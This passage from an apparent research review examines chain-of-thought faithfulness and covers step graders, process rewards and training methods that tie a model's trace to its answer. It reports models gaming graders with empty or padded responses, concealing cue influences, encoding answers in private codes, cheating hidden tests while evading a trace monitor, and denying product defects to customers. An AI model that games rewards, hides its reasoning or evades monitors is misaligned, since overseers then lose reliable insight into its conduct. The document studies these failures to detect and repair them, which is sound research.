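The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to write out its reasoning about a proof and label each step as correct or incorrect. For a proof with an error, most of the reward depended on the share of correct steps it labelled correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labelled incorrect. This product is zero if the model labels every step as correct.

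The table compares graders on three tests. The first column gives the share of 200 proofs on which a grader labelled every step correctly. The Hard2Verify column gives accuracy at judging whole responses, averaged over right and wrong ones, so it can't be compared with the 37.3 above.

| Grader | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 |
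| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 |

Lean's labels helped more on proofs, and human labels helped more on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Training another copy of the model to solve problems raised its solving accuracy from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its grading stayed the same or got worse.

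Better grading has so far modestly improved the selection of correct proofs. When the grader trained on Lean labels chose among 16 attempts at Olympiad-level problems, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

Even labels from an exact checker contain mistakes, because Lean checks the formal version of a step, which can be faulty when the prose version is sound. When a Claude model audited steps from the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps in each class to be sound. The four commercial models that the researchers tested all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 benchmark proofs, and some of those labels may be wrong.

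### When step scores become the reward

Reinforcement learning on final answers can make traces valid less often, as it did for one of the maze models. A reward for valid steps should counteract this, and some evidence suggests that it does. *GRACE* (2026) measured whether each step agreed with a passage the model had to use. The paper calls this faithfulness, but the measure is closer to trace validity because it compares the text with the passage, not with the model's computation. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on a task reward raised its task score but lowered its agreement with the passage from 67.7 to 63.6. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, adding a step grader to the reward improved both measures.

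A model can also learn to get high scores from the grader without reasoning well. In an experiment in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained on the scores of an ordinary step grader ended up writing empty or nonsensical responses, which the grader scored highly. With a grader trained without human labels, this kind of failure came much later, and the model eventually wrote one step and stopped. Multiplying step scores similarly favors short responses, because an added step cannot raise the product. Twenty sound steps scored at 0.97 each have a product of 0.54, compared with 0.91 for three.

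*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes the opposite failure, padding, in which models learned to write correct steps that added no information. It introduces a penalty for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. For reasons like these, *VeriGate* (2026) describes step graders as a risky main source of reward.

Padding matters for faithfulness because the answer does not depend on it. A trace full of padding could score high for validity even though little of the trace describes how the model reached its answer.

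### Why a valid step may be idle

A step grader's score depends only on the question and the text, so two models that write the same trace get the same score, even if one computed its answer from the written steps and the other recalled the answer and wrote the steps around it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added two numbers by carrying the one would get full marks, although the model did not add them that way. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states that a grader of this kind "cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalization".

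Process supervision can favour the less faithful of two traces. If a model computes 17 × 4 as 58 and writes that down, the grader penalises an accurate report of its computation. The model may then learn to multiply correctly, as the developer wants, or it may learn to write the correct product while getting its answer some other way.

Linking the text to an exact checker does not remove the problem. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models so that a small added network could recover a checker's verdict from the models' internal activity at the words of an explanation. In an experiment with code, the network recovered the verdict 98.6% of the time. The explanations contained correct claims in the required format, but their prose described unrelated algorithms.

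### Problems that require writing

If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out steps, a correct answer probably came through the text, and most likely through the valid steps. Rewarding valid steps on such problems would then mostly reward steps that the model uses. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* takes a related view, treating the trace as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning rather than as a story about the model's reasoning.

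Several results fit this argument. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared what can be detected about a model's final answer from its internal activity with what a reader can tell from the trace so far. On easier questions, the answer was often detectable internally long before a reader could tell it from the trace. This gap was smaller on harder questions. In a replication across 11 models, Dhoot found that models often followed simple hints without saying so, but seldom did this when using the hint required a computation.

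*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looked for consequential steps, which are steps critical to the model's final answer. They appeared in 58% of ordinary responses but in only 15% of responses to prompts with a cue that offered an answer. The paper also found that larger models and longer thinking help mainly by letting a model effectively solve more problems before it begins its response. If so, the argument applies to fewer problems as models improve.

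Reasoning on hard problems can also include steps that don't help produce the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tested models on difficult science and mathematics questions and found that 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the predicted answer had changed for the last time. Some of that text may be checking, but none of it led the model to the answer, and a step grader would score it like any other text.

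Anthropic reports, in its summary of the study by Chen and colleagues, that traces were less faithful on average when questions were harder, which seems to contradict the argument directly. But those questions came with hints, and a hint lets the model reach the answer without reasoning, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's cosine problem. Difficulty is therefore not enough to make a trace faithful if the model has a shortcut.

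An experiment could test this by training two copies of a model, one with rewards for valid steps and one with rewards for final answers alone. Both would then face problems that the original model cannot solve without a trace, and others that it can. The experimenter would alter a number in a step and see whether the answer changed as that number implies, as Nwadike and colleagues suggest. Three findings would support the argument:

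- Answers depend on valid steps much more often on the first set of problems than on the second.
- On the first set, they depend on valid steps more often than on invalid ones.
- The copy with step rewards shows at least as much dependence as the other copy.

The experimenter would have to count separately the cases where the model openly corrects the altered number. They would also still need to plant hints, because an answer can depend on a step that came from a hint, as in the cosine problem.

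### Graders that prefer a trace without the cue

Reward models that score whole responses may have made some older models less faithful. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that when a professor's opinion in the prompt changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with rewards for final answers, whereas developers of ordinary chat models often use a reward model that also scores the trace.

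Chua and Evans also tested which responses such a reward model would score higher. For each question where a cue had changed the answer, they sampled ten more responses and paired those that gave the same answer but differed in whether they mentioned the cue's influence. GPT-4o rated each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that left out the influence scored higher in 63% of pairs from a Gemini model and 71% from a Qwen model. A rule that checks only the answer would have scored both responses equally.

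The evidence is indirect, as Chua and Evans say. GPT-4o was used in place of the companies' unreleased reward models, and it rated whole responses, not steps. Length may also have influenced its ratings, since always choosing the shorter response would have favoured the unfaithful one in 69% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

A step grader could have the same preference for a different reason. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to mark unreasonable steps as negative, and "The professor chose B, so I should go with B" is a poor argument. The grader would then penalise that sentence, even though it is the only one that reports what decided the answer.

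Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested how training affected Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks. In the first, they gave the model algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, but told it not to use them. In the second, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence about a worker and had to avoid gender stereotypes. Two existing reward models ranked Llama's responses, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the highest-ranked response to the lowest.

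They also tried giving the reward model information from outside the trace. The model that wrote the trace answered each question again without the forbidden information. If its answer was right or stereotypical only when that information was available, they added a note to the response saying the model had used it. The table uses the same test to show how often the trained models relied on the forbidden information without disclosing it.

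| Training | Algebra with solutions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| 8B reward model, response only | 34.0% | 9.8% |
| 8B reward model, response and note | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| 27B reward model, response only | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| 27B reward model, response and note | 32.5% | 11.7% |

Training on the response alone made concealment more common in three of the four cases. The note reduced concealment in every case, though only slightly in algebra. Even when the note works, it covers only influences that the researchers thought to remove. Ferreira and colleagues report that other work in 2025 found that penalising unwanted content in traces can hide it without ending the behaviour.

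### The model's own steps and other people's

A grader can learn from errors that a model made by itself or from errors that someone planted. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wanted natural errors, so they never told the writing model to make a mistake, and they withheld Lean's error messages so that it could not repair its proofs. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a symbolic checker to construct faulty reasoning chains, which gives control over the position and type of the first error. Planted errors can cover more types, but they may not resemble the mistakes models make in practice. Natural errors are realistic when collected but become outdated, because they come from particular models and a model in training soon makes different ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which addresses this by updating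 the grader on the latest traces from the model being trained.

The source of the steps matters even more for the model that learns to write them. When a grader rewards a step the model sampled itself, training reinforces whatever computation produced it. If the step was a guess, the model will often guess wrongly on other problems, and the grader will then penalize those guesses. When the step comes from a teacher, the grader can confirm that it is true but not that the student could have known it. Grading the steps therefore doesn't remove the main risk of learning from a better-informed teacher.

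Uesato and colleagues found that training a model on human-written solutions led to fewer trace errors than training it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Most of that gap disappeared when an outcome grader ranked the model's own solutions for training and also selected the final one. With a grader, training on a model's own solutions can produce steps nearly as valid as those from training on human solutions, but the study did not measure which model's traces were more faithful.

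Heavy selection at each step can produce a training trace that the model would almost never have written in a single run, even though it wrote every step. In one of Uesato and colleagues' methods, the model proposed 96 candidates for each step, and the highest-scoring one became part of the training trace. Choosing the best of 96 complete solutions can make a given solution at most 96 times as likely as before. Choosing the best of 96 candidates at each of five steps raises that limit to 96⁵, or about 8 billion.

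Early in their project, Lightman and colleagues let labellers repair a trace by writing their own step when all the model's suggestions were wrong. The solution then continued from that step. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, or needed constant human help. The researchers dropped the practice, and the early phase makes up only about 5% of their data. A repaired trace can consist entirely of valid steps, but at each repair the model continues from a step it had failed to find. A student model trained on that trace would learn to write the step as if finding it had been routine.

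## Training methods that tie the text to the computation

A step grader can confirm that 17 × 4 is 68 without checking whether the model used that result. Since 2023, several groups have tried to train models directly to make their answers depend on their traces.

### Teaching a student to obey its rationale

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, worried that a student might learn to write a rationale and to predict an answer as two separate tasks. They gave a 20-billion-parameter teacher each question with its correct answer and had it write a supporting rationale. They then gave it a wrong answer, a′, and had it write a rationale for that as well, r′. The student, a model with three billion parameters, trained on the correct rationales and answers in the usual way, plus the extra loss

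− log P(a′ | q, r′),

where q is the question. A student that answers from the question alone does badly on this second part, because the same question now has different answers depending on the rationale.

The researchers measured faithfulness by how much a rationale helped another model predict the student's answer. The extra training loss raised this score and left accuracy about the same. It also made students more sensitive to damaged rationales. When the researchers replaced half of the tokens in each rationale, accuracy on common-sense questions fell by as little as 1.1 points for a student trained on human-written rationales, and by more for students trained with the extra loss.

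SCOTT's teacher wrote answer-conditioned rationales, and the researchers deliberately strengthened their dependence on the answer. At each step, the teacher got a bonus for tokens that were more likely given the right answer than given a wrong one. Asked why Sam Harris does not worship Shiva, the teacher wrote that Harris is a Hindu when it had no bonus, and that he is an atheist when it did. The second rationale supports the answer much better, but a student has to guess more to write it. A student can satisfy SCOTT's training objective by guessing "no", writing that Harris is an atheist and then answering "no". The skeleton method of Peng and colleagues tries to reduce the rationale's dependence on the answer.

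*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) divided the work between two small models. One learned from GPT-3's traces to prefer correct reasoning over reasoning that does not lead to the right answer. The other read the question and the trace and gave the answer. Its training included the extra loss used in SCOTT and another that made the right answer score higher after the right trace than after a wrong one. The researchers then replaced the trace with one for an altered question, such as "Does Poseidon resemble Neptune?" in place of "Does Poseidon resemble Vulcan?", and measured how far accuracy fell. On one set of yes-or-no questions, it fell 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning on traces and 39.9 points with their method. With models of 770 million parameters, the method also raised accuracy by 4.7 to 5.7 points on four datasets.

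Using one model to write the reasoning and another to answer prevents the answering model from drawing on the first model's internal activity, but the first model can still reach an answer before writing and then write reasoning that leads to it. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not evaluate a model's real internal reasoning.

Both methods reward a model for following a bad trace to a bad answer, which may also do harm that accuracy scores don't measure. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often treated altered steps in mathematics as errors and continued correctly, which lowered its score. A student trained to follow such steps instead could become worse at catching its own mistakes.

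Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead scored a model's traces with the early answering test and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones. On logic questions, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 0.40 to 0.51, while its accuracy fell from 47% to 43%. But fine-tuning on all of its traces also raised the score, to 0.49. On algebra problems, the score barely changed. Fine-tuning could raise Llama-3-8B's score on questions about common misconceptions, but accuracy dropped by about 20%.

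### A code that only the model can read

All three studies train the model so that its answer depends causally on its trace, but a model can satisfy that without writing anything informative. Suppose a model choosing between A and B learns to open its trace with "Okay" before answering A and "Hmm" before answering B, and the rest of the trace is fluent but has no effect on the answer. Swapping the first word changes the answer, so the answer depends on the trace. But a reader who doesn't know the code can't infer the answer from that word, and learns nothing true about the reasoning from the rest.

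Selecting traces by early answering doesn't prevent the student from using a code, such as "Okay" to mean A. SCOTT and the two-model method give some protection, because the student has to follow rationales that a different model wrote in ordinary English. The student could still rely on something superficial in those rationales. Paul and colleagues found that rationales for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that students fine-tuned in the ordinary way learned to copy it. SCOTT's measure of faithfulness doesn't rule out a code, because the model that predicted the student's answers was fine-tuned to do so and could have learned the code from examples.

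### Rewarding traces that let a reader predict the model

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, put a reader into the training loop. Their main version uses planted cues:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and answers it again without the cue.
2. A separate model, the simulator, reads the first question, trace and answer, and predicts the answer to the question without the cue.
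3. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to state openly that the cue influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the faithful traces and lowers that of the unfaithful ones, and the cycle repeats.

With R as a weight that depends on whether a trace helped or misled the simulator, the loss is roughly

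− R log p(faithful trace and answer) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(unfaithful trace and answer)).

The simulator should detect when a cue changed the answer, without inferring an influence where there was none. Hase and Potts score both abilities together as √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate)). For GPT-OSS-120B, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Task accuracy usually changed by only one or two points. Prompting a model to reason faithfully or for longer helped far less.

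The model would not earn this reward by writing in a private code, because the simulator has no training on the model's traces and can use only the ordinary meaning of the words. It also would not earn the reward by claiming that every cue influenced its answer, because that would cause false alarms.

The rewritten traces are composite because an admission such as "I followed the user" rests on a second run without the cue, which the student never sees. The low rate of false alarms suggests that the student can nevertheless detect when a cue has changed its answer. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. It reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten, and it did better on cues absent from training (81% against about 67%). Training on artificial traces can therefore still produce faithful reasoning if the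 text is checked against the student's own behaviour.

One example leaves unclear what the student model learned. A woman who ate her husband's last donut asks whether that was wrong and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion, called the act minor and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The new trace may describe a process the model already used before training. Or training may have changed the process to match the description, so that the model now works out its own view in writing and then defers to hers. The trace would be faithful in either case. Deleting the sentence about deferring and checking whether the model then answers yes would show whether that sentence affects the answer.

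The benefit is fairly narrow. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also tried ordinary follow-up questions, such as ones with "most" changed to "least". The simulator's accuracy improved by about two points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its traces were more helpful. Training on cues did not carry over to these questions. The method teaches a model to disclose the kind of influence it was trained on, but the other steps in its trace remain largely untested.

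### Rewarding traces that carry information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use no cues, labels or outside reader during training. They reward a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output, beyond what the prompt reveals already. The model samples n traces z₁, …, zₙ for a prompt x, each followed by an output. For a trace z with output o, the reward is

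r = (1/|o|) [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))],

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term measures how strongly the model's own trace leads to its output, and the second how strongly a typical trace for that prompt does.

Suppose there are four traces and the output is the single token "C". If "C" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If "C" has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is zero. The researchers cap the reward for traces that are already informative in order to improve the worst ones.

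With this reward alone, a model using the "Okay" and "Hmm" code would receive the full reward. The researchers therefore add a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given trace, compared with the model before this training. The model can still learn to write different traces, but it is penalized if "Okay" now leads to A when it did not before. The penalty discourages new codes without ruling them out, and it would leave in place any code the original model already had.

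The penalty does not prevent guessing. The student that opens by asserting that train C skips Leeds and then concludes that C arrives first earns a high reward, because its trace predicts its output very well. The reward is also nearly the same for reasoning as for an answer alone. On 50 science questions, the trained model's own traces scored 100.1 (in thousandths of a unit per token), and traces containing only the final answer scored 102.7.

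### Repairing damaged traces

Anwar and colleagues mainly tested the method on models that other training had left with less useful traces. In the hardest case, a seven-billion-parameter model had learned to pass the visible tests for a programming task while evading a monitor, a second model that read its traces. Its programs often failed additional hidden tests, and its traces rarely revealed this.

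| Training | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheating caught by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the damaged model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward without penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Traces in the second and fourth rows were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the improvement. Copying the finished program into the trace doesn't explain it either, because the monitor still caught 35.6% of the cheating when the researchers deleted such copies.

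In a second case, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from documents about monitoring to deny product defects and conceal its reasons when acting as a customer-support agent. The method reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor recognised 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

The third case is weaker. The researchers had trained GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter traces. This lowered a judge model's rating of how complete and readable its science traces were from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, and cut its accuracy on AIME from 77.9% to 58.8%. The method recovered 56% of the loss in rating, kept 80% of the reduction in tokens, and raised AIME accuracy to 64.2%. But a plain reward for longer traces did about as well on the ratings, so the model may mostly have benefited from writing more. When the researchers applied the method to the model that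 had not been trained to shorten its traces, accuracy held steady or improved.

To test whether the recovered text means what a reader would take it to mean, the researchers asked a judge model whether each output did what the trace had settled on. For the programs, agreement rose from 6.8% to 78.6% after training. The damaged model often described a general algorithm and then wrote a program that returned the expected test results, whereas the trained model more often described the program it actually wrote. The monitor caught 65 of the 88 cheating programs whose traces agreed with them, but only 6 of the 56 whose traces did not. Cutting the trace short also changed the outcome about six times as much as before training, measured by the average change in probability. On three sets of harmful requests, this causal influence did not increase, although the traces contained fewer plans that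 the model then failed to carry out.

Agreement of this kind is a stronger requirement than causal dependence, because a trace in a private code could affect what the model does without meeting it. When a trace meets it, a monitor can tell from the trace what the model is about to do, which is what a monitor most needs to know. The reasons given in the trace may still differ from the ones that led the model to do it.

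The researchers also swapped traces between the two versions of the programming model. The damaged model wrote correct programs from the other version's traces, so the training had changed the model's plans more than how it carried them out. Much of the text became accurate because the model stopped cheating, rather than because it started disclosing that it cheated.

### Can practice make a borrowed script true?

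Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't directly constrain what a trace means. But it trains the student on its own runs, which could matter if the student has learned a script from traces it didn't produce.

A student model may learn to write out each intermediate grid of numbers when it rotates and crops a matrix. In some runs it works out each grid from the previous one, and in others it writes plausible numbers and guesses the answer. If the problem is too hard to solve in one step, the first kind of run succeeds more often, so the reward makes it more common and the written grids gradually become an accurate description of the computation. If the model can find the answer without the grids, both kinds of run succeed and the reward favours neither.

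Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both halves of this argument in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for correct answers on 40 puzzle-like tasks. After training, the answer depended less on the trace in 19 of the tasks. Sufficiency, which measures whether a second model can reach an unambiguous answer from the trace without seeing the question, fell in 17. A copy trained to answer without a trace was about as accurate as the model that wrote traces on tasks where both scores ended low, but 18 percentage points less accurate where at least one was high.

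They then tested an initial stage of fine-tuning on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, using eight tasks with scores near zero. Without this stage, dependence fell to about 0.05 during reinforcement learning, and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With 64 or 512 o3-mini traces, dependence reached about 0.4, sufficiency reached 0.65 and 0.75 respectively, and accuracy finished well above 30%. On-policy training left the answer more closely tied to the trace when it started from another model's text than from the student's own.

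This is good evidence that a student's answers can come to depend on traces it learned to imitate, but it doesn't prove that those traces accurately describe the student's computation. Dependence may also rise because the student has learned to answer only after a trace, as seems to have happened with some models distilled from R1. Sufficiency compares the second model's answers with and without the question, so a trace that clearly points to one answer would pass even if the student gave another. In the paper's example of an improved trace, as printed, the student crops a row to "5 8" and then lists it in the final matrix as "5 5".

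The researchers also added dependence or sufficiency to the reward, without using borrowed traces. Raising either one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding dependence alone would also reward a model for writing in a private code, so it is reassuring that an outside reader found the traces from dependence training clearer too.

Models can also keep writing coherent traces after reinforcement learning even when they don't need them. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models fine-tuned on reasoning traces were right only 38% of the time, or 26% with synthetic traces. Reinforcement learning restored most of the accuracy in both cases. The models that started from non-synthetic traces reached about 71%, still below a model fine-tuned to answer directly. The traces stayed coherent with one reinforcement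 learning algorithm and became shorter with another. A model that skipped fine-tuning on traces stopped writing reasoning altogether and still earned rewards. Since direct answers were more accurate, the coherent traces may have persisted mainly because the models had already learned to write them.

What the student learns first probably matters too. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes synthetic tasks on which reinforcement learning generalised to new kinds of problem after fine-tuning on separate basic skills, but not after fine-tuning on whole traces. A student can hardly follow a trace if it cannot perform the individual steps. However, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that a Llama model needed fine-tuning on explicit traces before it could learn much from weak rewards, and reports that this fine-tuning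 made its reasoning more faithful.

### What a provenance record should contain

Yu and colleagues state who wrote their borrowed traces, that the prompt asked for an explanation as if to a student, and that they left the answers out of the training text. Without that last detail, a reader might suppose that accuracy had improved because the student had seen the solutions. A provenance record should give this kind of information for every trace in a training set:

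- Who or what wrote each part, where one run stops and the next begins, and whether the writer shares a base model with the student.
- The full prompt behind each part, next to the prompt that the student sees.
- Anything else the writer had, such as the answer, a worked solution or the result of another run. A tester can then look for guessing at the point where that information first affects the text.
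- The number of attempts at each question, the rule for keeping one, and the share that passed.
- The text before and after each edit, with the editor's instructions.
- The weight of each part in the loss.
- Every cue, monitor or faithfulness score that played a role in training or selection. A model that has practised admitting a professor's influence will do well on a test with professors, so Hase and Potts kept six cues for testing only.
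- The student's results before training, including its accuracy without a trace and how often it disclosed cues. Otherwise nobody can tell what the training changed.

For the joined trace for 17 × 24, with the failed attempt masked, the core of the record would fit in a small table.

| Text | Writer | What the writer had | Loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58. 340 + 58 = 398. | Student, first sample | The question | 0 |
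| Wait, let me check. | Script | 398 and the answer key | 1 |
| 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. | Student, second sample | The question | 1 |

The record should also include the share of first attempts in the whole dataset that were wrong, so that a tester can judge how much to infer from a later "Wait".
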